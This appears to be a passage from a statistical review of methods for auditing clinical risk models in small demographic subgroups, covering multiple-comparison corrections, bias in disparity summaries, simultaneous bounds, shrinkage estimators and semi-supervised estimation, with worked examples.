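The AUROC figure comes from the standard error formula that Riley and colleagues use. Their software finds the sample size by trial and error, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to calculate it directly.

When the estimates for two groups are equally precise, the smallest detectable gap is about the full width of either group's interval, so 3,070 patients in each group would be enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. When the comparison group is far larger, the smallest detectable gap is about 70% of the width of the subgroup's interval. Readers can use these ratios to estimate the smallest detectable gap when a published table gives intervals but not power.

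Riley and colleagues developed their method partly to replace rules of thumb. For example, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200. For a new test of ISARIC 4C, the COVID-19 deterioration model, Riley and colleagues calculated that they would need 149 events to estimate AUROC but 408 to estimate the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. The test would need 949 patients in total.

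That total is for the whole population. An ethnic group that made up 5% of those 949 patients would have about 47 members and 20 events. A representative study would need about 19,000 patients to include 949 from that group. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that researchers can set targets for interval width within minority subgroups, which would show the need for a larger sample at the planning stage.

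A study designed to reach a target number of events on average can still fall short. A subgroup of 3,070 patients has 246 events on average, but about half of such samples would have fewer. An evaluator who wants a 90% chance of at least 246 events needs to recruit about 3,330 patients.

Most other recent work on subgroups concerns developing models rather than evaluating them. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) estimated that, for a kidney injury model developed on 795 people, the intervals around patients' predicted risks would average 0.13 wide for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. Such estimates help developers decide whom to recruit, but they don't show how many Asian patients a test set needs.

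Subgroup audits often use existing datasets. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the expected interval width from the size of such a dataset before paying for the data.

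## What happens when many subgroups are compared at once?

Even if a model works equally well for everyone, a test at the 5% level finds a gap in 5% of test sets. An evaluator who runs ten independent tests on such a model has a chance of $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of at least one false alarm. With 78 independent tests, one for each subgroup in *KAISEN*, the chance would be 98%. (Subgroups that share patients give related results, which usually lowers it somewhat.)

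Comparing the best group with the worst makes this problem worse. Suppose ten groups each have 100 events and a true sensitivity of 80%, so every estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 12 points. An evaluator who tested this gap as if they had chosen the two groups in advance would find it significant in about 63% of test sets. With 12 events per group, as in the invented subgroup, the average gap would be 34 points.

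The confidence interval is also less reliable for the group with the lowest estimated performance. A 95% interval normally misses the true value 5% of the time. If the model performs equally well on ten groups, the interval for the lowest-scoring one misses about 22% of the time, because that group ranked last by chance. A new test set would give an unbiased estimate for that group.

### Why disparity summaries are too large

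Evaluators often summarize the gaps among many subgroups in a single number, such as the highest value minus the lowest, the mean absolute deviation (the groups' average distance from their mean) or the variance across groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six of these summaries in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* and found that all of them overstate the true differences on average.

Noise in the subgroup estimates inflates summaries of how much the groups differ, such as the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. If the groups are truly equal, the true gap is zero, but the measured gap can't be negative, so any noise pushes it up. If the groups do differ, the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best group, so on average it overstates that group's true performance. The lowest estimate is too low on average for the same reason.

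For the variance, we can calculate the excess exactly. Let $\mu_k$ be the true value in group $k$ and $Y_k=\mu_k+e_k$ the estimate, where the noise $e_k$ is independent between groups, averages zero and has standard error $\sigma_k$. With $K$ groups, the measured variance is

$$V(Y)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k\left(Y_k-\bar Y\right)^2.$$

Each deviation $Y_k-\bar Y$ is the sum of a true part, $\mu_k-\bar\mu$, and a noise part, $e_k-\bar e$. After squaring, the cross terms average zero. The squared noise parts add up, on average, to

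$$\sum_k\sigma_k^2-\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2=\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

Dividing by $K-1$ gives

$$E\left[V(Y)\right]=V(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The expected variance of the measured sensitivities is therefore the true variance plus the mean squared standard error. If the ten groups' true sensitivities had a standard deviation of 3 points and the mean squared standard error were 16, the measured standard deviation would be about 5 points, because $9+16=25$. Small groups contribute most of the excess variance. If one of the ten groups had 12 events instead of 100, the excess would rise from 16 to about 28.

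This also distorts comparisons between attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model tested across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the same people are divided evenly in both cases, the language groups are smaller and their estimates noisier, so the model's performance appears to vary more by language than by age, even if the true differences are the same.

Since the formula gives the size of the excess, an evaluator can estimate it and subtract it:

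$$\hat V=V(Y)-\frac1K\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^2.$$

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. They trace this correction to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. Researchers who combine many studies use it to separate real differences between studies from noise.

### Why resampling adds the noise twice

The corrected variance is still a point estimate, and bootstrapping it doesn't give a reliable confidence interval. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in every group or between 10 and 90 in each. The true performance was either 80% in all groups or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% percentile bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

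| Group sizes | True performance | No correction | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The intervals fail for the same reason as those for binned calibration error: resampling adds noise to a test set that is already noisy. In a group of $n$ people, the estimate $Y$ varies around the true value $\mu$ with variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. A replicate $Y^*$ then varies around $Y$ with variance $Y(1-Y)/n$, which averages $\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left(1-\frac1n\right)$. Adding the two gives

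$$\text{Var}(Y^*)=\left(2-\frac1n\right)\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n},$$

which is almost twice the original noise. With 50 people per group and a true performance of 80% everywhere, the measured variance averages 0.0032 and the replicates average 0.0063, although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the usual correction from each replicate leaves about 0.003, as if the groups really differed with a standard deviation of almost 6 points.

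The double-corrected estimator subtracts both layers of noise from the variance of each replicate:

$$\hat V^*=V(Y^*)-\frac1K\sum_k\left(2-\frac1{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}.$$

The interval's coverage was between 93% and 99.7%. Coverage exceeds 95% when the groups are equal because the estimate can't go below zero, so the interval can miss the true value on only one side.

Lum and colleagues also tried both methods on the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records that researchers use to test income predictions. They compared the model's sensitivity across five racial groups and across eight age groups. In both comparisons, the uncorrected interval for the variance between groups excluded zero and the double-corrected interval included it. The uncorrected result isn't evidence of a disparity, because the variance in a resample is positive unless every group ties exactly, so the interval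 could hardly have included zero. The corrected result doesn't show that the groups are equal either, because the smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test set.

The double correction probably still removes too little noise in very small groups. $Y^*(1-Y^*)$ averages $(1-1/n)^2$ times $\mu(1-\mu)$, a factor of 0.84 for 12 events and 0.44 for three. The simulations had no groups smaller than 10, and no independent test of the method seems to have appeared. Lum and colleagues wanted it compared with other methods for combining studies. Slides on the work in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list a correction for the difference between the highest and lowest values as future work.

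An evaluator who wants to use that summary can simulate the differences that noise alone would produce. In each simulation, they give every group the same true sensitivity, draw the number of flagged events in each group, and record the difference between the highest and lowest estimated sensitivities. With ten groups and a standard error of 4 points in each, this difference exceeds 18 points in 5% of simulations, so a measured difference of 15 points would be unremarkable.

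### Stricter tests for each group

Evaluators test each group separately to find the ones for which the model performs poorly, because a disparity summary doesn't identify them. They make each test stricter to account for the number of groups tested.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests at the 0.05 level, a P value must be below 0.005 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Holm's version compares the smallest P value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. It also limits that chance to 5%, and it never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni.

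The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, set out the steps. The evaluator sorts the $m$ P values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the groups with the $k$ smallest P values. Suppose an audit of ten groups gives five P values above 0.2 and these five:

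| P value | Limit without correction | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The evaluator would flag five groups without a correction, one with Bonferroni (or Holm) and four with Benjamini-Hochberg.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter, so more patients are needed. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 70% and 80% with 80% power, an evaluator needs 291 events per group for a single test. With a Bonferroni correction, this rises to about 490 for ten tests and about 670 for 78 tests.

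The number of tests also depends on which groups the evaluator compares. Comparing every pair of 78 subgroups would take 3,003 tests, and Sutariya and Petersen warn that correcting for so many would probably hide differences that matter. Their toolbox, *meval*, therefore tests each subgroup once against a comparison group and applies Holm's correction. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. An evaluator who looks at 78 groups and tests the worst three has in effect run 78 tests.

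### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap. Women and women over 75 share many patients, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take advantage of this. Let $w_G$ be the share of test patients in group $G$ and $\hat d_G$ the group's measured gap from the average. For groups that aren't too small, their method works essentially like this:

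1. Draw a resample from the whole test set and compute every group's gap, $d^*_G$.
2. Compute $\sqrt{w_G}\,(d^*_G-\hat d_G)$ for each group. The square root puts the noise in small and large groups on a similar scale.
3. Keep only the largest of these values.
4. Repeat many times and let $t^*$ be the value that 95% of these maxima fall below.
5. For each group, report the lower bound $\hat d_G-t^*/\sqrt{w_G}$.

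In large samples, there is a 95% probability that all the bounds hold at once. The evaluator can therefore pick out any group after seeing all the results without invalidating its bound. The bounds are narrower than Bonferroni's because the groups overlap, and without overlap they are almost as wide.

The method gives up precision in tiny groups. Cherian and Candès set a floor at 1% of the test set. Below it, halving a group's size quadruples the distance from the estimate to the bound, instead of multiplying it by 1.4. In their own simulations with a 90% coverage target, this version covered all the true values in 81% to 87% of trials with 400 people or fewer, and in 86.5% to 91% of trials with 800 or more.

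Tang and colleagues tested an earlier step of the method, without the rescaling for group size, and found coverage of 89% to 93% against a target of 95%. Their alternative, empirical likelihood, reached 94% to 95%. It measures how far one would have to reweight the test patients to make the data fit a proposed gap. The bootstrap's coverage did not improve between 2,000 and 8,000 people, although in theory it should have. One possible explanation is that Tang and colleagues used a one-sided critical value to build two-sided regions, which would give coverage of about 90%.

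Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for certifying that a model works adequately for a list of groups than for flagging groups for attention. For certification, they keep the chance of even one false certificate low. They consider an occasional mistake less harmful in flagging, so there they control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. They applied this to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, they looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, whereas earlier work had concentrated on race.

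### Does correction protect small groups or hide harm to them?

The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that an audit of many subgroups will almost certainly find a gap, and someone may then change the model to fix a gap that was only noise.

The argument against correction is that small groups lose the most power to detect a real shortfall. In the invented subgroup, an uncorrected test finds a shortfall if the model flags 6 or fewer of the 12 events. After a Bonferroni correction for 78 tests, the model would have to flag 3 or fewer. If the model's true miss rate in the subgroup were 60%, the uncorrected test would detect the shortfall in 84% of test sets and the corrected one in 23%. A developer could also make the audit more lenient by adding subgroups that nobody is worried about.

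Controlling the false discovery rate is a partial answer, since it costs less power. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, raise a more basic issue, which is who has to prove what. Their "optimist" assumes that the model performs well enough in every group until the data show otherwise. Their "pessimist" assumes that it fails some group until the data show that it performs well enough in all of them. For each group with estimate $\hat p$ and $k$ patients who count, they compute

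$$\hat p\pm1.64\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}}.$$

The optimist's score for the model is the lowest upper limit among the groups, and the pessimist's is the lowest lower limit.

| Group in the invented test set | Sensitivity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup, 12 events | 75% | 54.5% | 95.5% |
| Everyone else, 388 events | 79.9% | 76.6% | 83.2% |

The optimist's score is 83.2%, which comes entirely from the larger group. The subgroup is so small that its poor result has no influence. The pessimist's score is 54.5% and comes from the subgroup. Correcting for 78 groups would raise the optimist's score to 86% and lower the pessimist's to 35%. So correction makes harm harder to prove if the auditor assumes the model is adequate, and makes adequacy harder to prove if the auditor assumes it isn't. (With 12 events, Wilson limits would be safer than this formula.)

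Himmelreich and colleagues also worry that the optimist's score gives developers an incentive not to collect more data. If the subgroup had 120 events and the same sensitivity of 75%, its upper limit would fall from 95.5% to 81.5%, and the score would fall with it. In their experiment on 18 public datasets, however, the score tended to rise as they added people from the critical group. But they retrained the model with the extra people each time and tested it partly on people in its training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an evaluator adds test patients for a finished model, where the incentive remains.

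Hardly any model could meet the pessimist's standard in a group with 12 events, so applying it strictly could deny patients a useful model because the data are thin. It seems reasonable to choose how strictly to correct for multiple comparisons based on what happens after a group is flagged. If a flag leads only to more data collection or a review of patients' records, missing a harmed group is worse than a false alarm, and a lenient correction, or none, makes sense. Changing the model calls for stronger evidence, preferably from new patients. Evaluators can also name the few most important groups in advance, correct only for those, and treat the rest of the audit as exploratory. Either way, they should publish every group's uncorrected interval and the number of groups they examined, so that readers can apply a different standard.

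### Tools for intersectional audits

*meval*, software designed for medical imaging, examines subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. The user sets a minimum group size and the number of attributes to combine, and the software displays the groups that rank highest on P value and gap size together. Sutariya and Petersen tried it on a model that detects malignant skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because malignancy was more common in some than in others, but no difference in AUROC was significant. The minimum group size keeps the output manageable but excludes the smallest groups. Sharing information between groups can allow more of them to be included. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) does this for clinical risk models but notes that some groups are still too small for a useful estimate.

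Other tools look for the subgroups themselves, which can involve a large number of hidden tests. To find the age at which a model starts to fail, a program might try every possible cut-off. *FairTree* offers a way to avoid this. Debelak sorts the $n$ patients by age and keeps a running total of their prediction errors $R$ (predicted minus observed), after subtracting the average error:

$$W(t)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{i\le nt}\left(R_{(i)}-\bar R\right).$$

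Here $t$ is the share of patients counted so far and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays fairly close to zero. If the model underestimates risk in older patients, the total rises as younger patients are counted and then falls as older ones are added. The result is significant at the 5% level if the total's maximum distance from zero exceeds 1.358, so one test covers every age cut-off. The test checks calibration, not sensitivity, and an evaluator who repeats it for several attributes still has to correct for the number of attributes tested.

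Some tools do not correct for the number of comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues' algorithm tests each subgroup at the same significance level however many there are, so it would flag about four of 78 subgroups even if the model performed equally well on all of them.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the same intervals to build a new disparity summary, the average "significant excess" across all groups. A group's excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. An interval from −16 to −7 points counts as 7, and one from −30 to +20 counts as 0. Averaging the excess instead of the absolute gap removes nearly all the upward bias caused by noise. If the groups are equal and each has a standard error of 4 points, the average excess is below 0.1 points, while the average absolute gap is about 3.

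The same paper uses this idea to train models, so that they don't sacrifice accuracy to fix gaps that are only noise. But the excess greatly understates harm to small groups. If the invented subgroup's true sensitivity were 10 points below everyone else's, its excess would average less than 1 point. A wider interval can never raise the score, so a developer could again look better by testing fewer patients.

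## Can data from other patients sharpen a small subgroup's estimate?

An evaluator can leave out a subgroup that seems too small, as *P-WIN deployment* did in children's intensive care for every subgroup with fewer than 10 deteriorations. Another option is to flag the subgroup without testing it, as *KAISEN* does. Partial pooling is an alternative that estimates a subgroup's performance partly from its own patients and partly from related subgroups. The rationale is that a model with a sensitivity near 80% in most groups is unlikely to have a sensitivity of 30% in another.

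### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true sensitivities of many subgroups scatter around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. One subgroup's own estimate is $Z$, with standard error $\sigma$. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta=wZ+(1-w)\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This weight minimizes the average squared error. Sampling noise contributes $w^2\sigma^2$ to that error, and the group's true distance from the mean contributes $(1-w)^2\tau^2$. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the formula for $w$. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it pulls $Z$ towards $\mu$. The pull is stronger when $Z$ is noisier.

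Suppose an audit covers many groups with an average sensitivity of 80% and a $\tau$ of 5 points. The invented subgroup has 12 events and a standard error of 11.5 points, so $w$ is $25/(25+133)$, or 0.16. Its measured sensitivity of 75% becomes 79.2%. In a group with 388 events, $w$ is 0.86, and the same 75% would become 75.7%. The typical error falls from 11.5 to 4.6 points in the small group and hardly changes in the large one.

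The evaluator has to estimate $\tau$ from the groups themselves, by subtracting the noise from the variance across groups. Much depends on the answer. These are the results for 9 of 12 at different values:

| Spread of true sensitivities ($\tau$) | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3% | 79.9% | 76% to 84% |
| 5 points | 16% | 79.2% | 70% to 88% |
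| 10 points | 43% | 77.9% | 63% to 93% |
| 20 points | 75% | 76.3% | 57% to 96% |

The same 12 patients produce all four intervals. An audit of four racial groups has only four numbers from which to estimate $\tau$, so a narrow pooled interval there would owe more to a guess than to data. (The flat-prior Bayesian interval of Ferrara and colleagues borrows nothing from other groups, so it avoids this problem but is no narrower.)

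### Modelling the predicted risks

Miller and colleagues pool the predicted risks instead of the metric. An evaluator who can describe how the risks are distributed among a small group's patients with and without the event can calculate its AUROC and false positive rate and, with the event rate, its positive predictive value. The method has five steps:

1. Choose an evaluation model, which describes the clinical prediction model's output. In the simplest case, the logarithm of the predicted risk follows a bell curve whose mean depends on the patient's outcome, demographic attributes and clinical data such as blood pressure.
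2. Fit it to all the test patients at once with Bayesian methods. The result is a few thousand posterior draws, each a plausible set of parameters.
3. Check whether it predicts the scores of held-out patients in each subgroup at least as well as a smoothed histogram of that subgroup's own scores. If it doesn't, revise it or go back to the ordinary estimate.
4. For each draw, simulate a new score for every patient, given the patient's actual outcome and attributes.
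5. Compute each subgroup's metric from the simulated scores.

With 4,000 draws, 12 events become 48,000 simulated ones, but these add no information beyond what the evaluation model learned from the real patients. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to come from resampling the real patients.

Refitting the evaluation model on every resample would be slow, so Miller and colleagues reweight the draws they already have. If patient $i$ appears $m_i$ times in resample $b$, draw $\lambda_r$ gets a weight proportional to

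$$\frac{P(D_b\mid\lambda_r)}{P(D\mid\lambda_r)}=\prod_i P(s_i\mid\lambda_r)^{\,m_i-1},$$

where $D$ is the test set, $D_b$ the resample and $s_i$ the patient's score. Draws that fit the repeated patients well gain weight, and draws that fit the omitted patients well lose it. After capping the largest weights, the evaluator picks draws with these probabilities and recomputes the metric to get one bootstrap replicate.

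Miller and colleagues tested this in two settings where they could compare estimates with approximately true values. In the first, they simulated five million people from US health survey statistics, defined elevated cardiovascular risk as a Framingham score above 10%, and invented six versions of a prediction model. They then drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. In the second, they used 96,229 hospital admissions of 67,467 people with diabetes and a model that predicts readmission. They treated the results on the full dataset as true and drew ten samples of 5,000 records each.

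In all six simulated versions, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary method. The gains were largest in the smallest groups, and the diabetes data showed the same pattern. This comparison favors the evaluation models, though, because in a real audit nobody knows beforehand which one will be most accurate.

Choosing badly can do harm. If the scores follow bell curves with a common standard deviation $s$, and the means for patients with and without the event differ by $\delta$, then

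$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

In the simplest evaluation model, race, sex and age each shift the scores of patients with and without the event by the same amount. This makes $\delta$, and therefore the AUROC, the same in every subgroup, so using the model to look for gaps in AUROC assumes that there are none. Adding clinical data allows some variation, but when the simulated scores depended on interactions between attributes, even this version had much larger errors in AUROC than the ordinary method. The check in step 3 detected the problem. A model with many interactions did worse than the simpler one when the scores had no interactions.

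The intervals are a bigger weakness. Miller and colleagues' coverage figures for 95% AUROC intervals show more than the slight overconfidence they describe. The simulated column is for the most complex of the six versions.

| Evaluation model | Simulated population | Diabetes admissions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bootstrap) | 92% | 95% |
| Demographics and outcome only | 46% | 22% |
| With clinical data added | 54% | 87% |
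| With clinical data and interactions | 87% | 89% |
| The same, with reweighted draws | 72% | 83% |
| Multilevel model, with reweighted draws | 72% | 86% |

An interval that misses the true value 28% of the time is seriously overconfident. Reweighting is part of the reason, because a full bootstrap of the interaction model had clearly better coverage in the simulated population. The point estimates are still useful, but an evaluator who needs a reliable interval for AUROC would have done better with the ordinary bootstrap.

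### Regression on the metric itself

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues predicts each subgroup's ordinary estimate from the subgroup's characteristics. The method works for any metric, even when the software gives no risk score, but each metric needs its own regression.

The diabetes data have 32 subgroups, defined by four categories of race or ethnicity, four age bands and two genders. The regression has 42 demographic features. Ten of them indicate a single attribute, such as being Hispanic, and connect subgroups that share it. The other 32 each indicate one subgroup, so that subgroup's estimate can differ from what its attributes predict. Seven more features describe the patients' health and outcomes, such as the average number of diagnoses and the readmission rate.

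With 49 features and 32 estimates, an ordinary regression would reproduce every noisy estimate exactly. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. For subgroup $a$ with estimate $Z_a$, standard error $\sigma_a$ and features $\phi^a$, it minimises

$$\sum_a\frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

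Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary estimates. With a very large $\lambda$, every subgroup gets the same weighted average. Cross-validation, which fits the regression on part of the data and scores it on the rest, picks a value in between.

The standard errors need care, because a subgroup of six patients can't provide a reliable one. Herlihy and colleagues assume that $\sigma_a^2=\sigma^2/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of patients in the subgroup, and estimate one shared $\sigma^2$ from all of them. This turned out to be valuable by itself. Ordinary estimates with these shared standard errors had coverage close to the intended level, while percentile bootstrap intervals computed within each subgroup fell well short. If the model had flagged all 12 events in the invented subgroup, a standard error based on the 80% sensitivity of other groups would give an interval from 77% to 100%, where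 the bootstrap gives one of zero width. The evaluator has borrowed only the amount of noise, so the estimate itself hasn't moved towards anyone else's. (For sensitivity, it would be better to divide by the number of events than by the number of patients.)

The lasso's estimates are biased by design, so a simple bootstrap around them gives intervals that are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues first use the lasso to select features, then fit a second regression that penalises only the features the lasso didn't select. To get an interval, they resample the residuals (the differences between the regression's predictions and the estimates it was fitted to) and repeat the fit.

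They compared the methods on 20 test sets of 5,000 patients, treating the results from 73,988 admissions as the true values. Structured regression and two simple shrinkage formulas were substantially more accurate than both the ordinary estimates and the method of Miller and colleagues, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The structured regression intervals had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, which helps but wouldn't be enough to give a subgroup with 12 events a reliable estimate. Miller and colleagues' method gave the narrowest intervals, but their coverage was well below the intended level. The comparison may understate how well that method can perform, because its evaluation model had no indicators for the 32 individual subgroups.

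Herlihy and colleagues also test which attributes explain the differences between subgroups. They use an F-test, which checks whether adding a set of features to a regression improves the fit more than chance would. For the share of patients selected for extra care, the false positive rate and accuracy, demographic attributes improved the fit even when the regression already included the health features. For AUROC, the miss rate and positive predictive value, none of the features improved the fit. They attribute the result for the miss rate to a lack of data rather than to equal performance.

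These tests can also mislead. In one artificial example, only the number of diagnoses affected the metric, yet the test detected an interaction between age and race, with a P value that rounds to zero. The metric had very little noise, so small errors in each subgroup's average number of diagnoses were probably enough to look like an interaction.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that improves point estimates further. It treats a subgroup's performance as the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute, effects for combinations of attributes and a remainder specific to the subgroup. The size of each kind of effect is estimated from the data, so the estimate for women over 75 uses data from other women and from older men in whatever proportion seems justified. On a version of the diabetes data, the method significantly outperformed structured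 regression, mostly in the smaller groups.

*SureMap* can also use results from other institutions that test the same model, and they need to share only each group's estimate and size. Khodak and colleagues tested this on an income model trained on Californian census data and evaluated in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Sharing typically halved the error and reduced it in all but two places. Hospitals that buy the same product could share estimates this way, although patient populations may differ more between hospitals than census respondents do between states.

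### A COVID-19 model and a group of 55 patients

*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* examines a model that a health system in the US Midwest used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. A flagged patient who recovers after a transfer looks like a false alarm, so the researchers estimated what the error rates would have been without transfers, with readmission or death within 30 days as the event.

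They rewrite a group's miss rate as

$$\text{miss rate in group}=\text{overall miss rate}\times\frac{\text{group's share of missed events}}{\text{group's share of all events}}.$$

In the invented test set, the model missed 81 of 400 events, or 20.25%. The subgroup had 3.7% of the missed events and 3% of all events, which gives $20.25\%\times3.7/3=25\%$, the same as counting 3 missed out of 12 directly. The formula alone therefore doesn't make the estimate more precise. The gain comes from estimating the two shares with regression models, in which every patient contributes a probability of having the event and, for the share of all events, a probability of belonging to the subgroup.

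Using other patients' data this way requires assuming that a patient's group adds no information about the risk of the event beyond the rest of the record. This is a concern in an audit because if a group has more undiagnosed illness than its records suggest, the model will probably miss more of that group's patients, and the estimator would tend to understate this. The researchers report that violations of the assumption did little damage in their simulations.

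The test set had 3,649 patients, of whom 13.9% were Black and 1.5%, or about 55, were American Indian or Alaska Native. The new estimator gave a much narrower interval for Black patients, who had only 11 missed events. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method gave a miss rate of 100% and no interval. The new estimator gave a more believable rate, but its interval ran from 0 to 100%.

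To learn how to predict group membership, the researchers also tried using the records of 8,449 patients in the same health system who had no risk score. An automatic procedure set these patients' weight at 0.4%, so they contributed almost nothing.

### Patients without a recorded outcome

Outcomes can be missing because a specialist has to establish them. Labelling one discharge summary can take 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians, so a hospital may have a model's predictions for thousands of patients but confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use data from patients with and without a confirmed diagnosis.

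Within each demographic group, they fit a regression to the labelled patients that predicts the outcome from the model's score, its decision to flag or not, and other data such as age and insurance. They apply it to the group's unlabelled patients. A flagged patient with a 30% probability of the event then counts as 0.3 of an event and 0.3 of a flagged event. If $m_i$ is this probability and $D_i$ is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for others,

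$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_i D_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Because the regression includes the flag, its probabilities add up to the true number of events among the flagged labelled patients, and likewise among the unflagged ones. A poorly chosen regression can therefore waste information but won't bias the result in large samples.

Gao and Gronsbell applied this to a model that detects depression in the discharge summaries of critical care patients, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. The variance of the gap in sensitivity between White and non-White patients fell by at least 43.5%, which makes the interval about a quarter narrower. If the invented subgroup gained as much, its 12 events would give the precision of about 21, and its standard error would fall from 11.5 to 8.7 percentage points. More unlabelled patients couldn't remove the rest of the noise, because the regression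 is still fitted to the labelled ones.

The extra patients come from the same group, so the group's estimate isn't pulled towards those of other groups. But each group needs enough labelled patients for its own regression. With 100 labelled patients in total and about 40 in the smaller group, coverage dropped, though no more than it did for the ordinary method. The labelled patients must also be a random sample, at least within each group, so charts that clinicians reviewed because something looked wrong wouldn't qualify.

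An earlier method by Ji and colleagues lacks these precautions and assumes a particular mathematical relationship between score and risk. In a simulation where that assumption was wrong, the method substantially understated the gap in sensitivity. Coverage of its 95% intervals was near 70% with 400 labelled patients and fell below 40% with 1,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

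*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs even fewer labels when several models predict the same outcome. Patients with and without the event tend to form two overlapping clusters when plotted by the models' scores. The method estimates the shape of each cluster, gives every unlabelled patient a probability of belonging to each, and uses those probabilities to draw outcomes, from which it computes the metrics. In tests that included emergency patients in Boston, with 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the point estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The method risks circularity in a subgroup audit, because if all the models give low scores to the same sick patients, it will tend to count those patients as healthy and leave the missed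 events out of the estimate.

### Can pooling hide the harm an audit is looking for?

A subgroup for which a model works badly is unusual by definition, and pooling pulls its estimate towards the average. Suppose again that other groups average 80% sensitivity and $\tau$ is 5 points. We can then calculate how pooling affects a subgroup with 12 events at different true sensitivities. The typical errors are root mean squares in percentage points, and the interval from the subgroup's own data is a Wilson interval.

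| True sensitivity | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, own data | Typical error, pooled | Coverage, own data | Coverage, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.8 | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 13.2 | 8.7 | 95% | 51% |
| 60% | 76.8% | 14.1 | 17.0 | 97% | below 0.1% |

When the subgroup's true value is 70%, the pooled estimate shrinks a 10-point shortfall to less than 2 points, yet it is still closer to the truth than the subgroup's own estimate. The studies above mostly judged methods by average accuracy, but a method can win every such comparison and still be poor at finding harm. When the true value is 60%, the pooled estimate is both less accurate than the subgroup's own and worse at finding harm.

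If $\tau$ really is 5, a true sensitivity of 60% is four standard deviations from the average and should almost never occur. But the evaluator estimated $\tau$ mostly from groups with plenty of data, and the smallest group may be an exception because the developers had so few of its patients to learn from. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. They consider it essential to look at confidence intervals as well.

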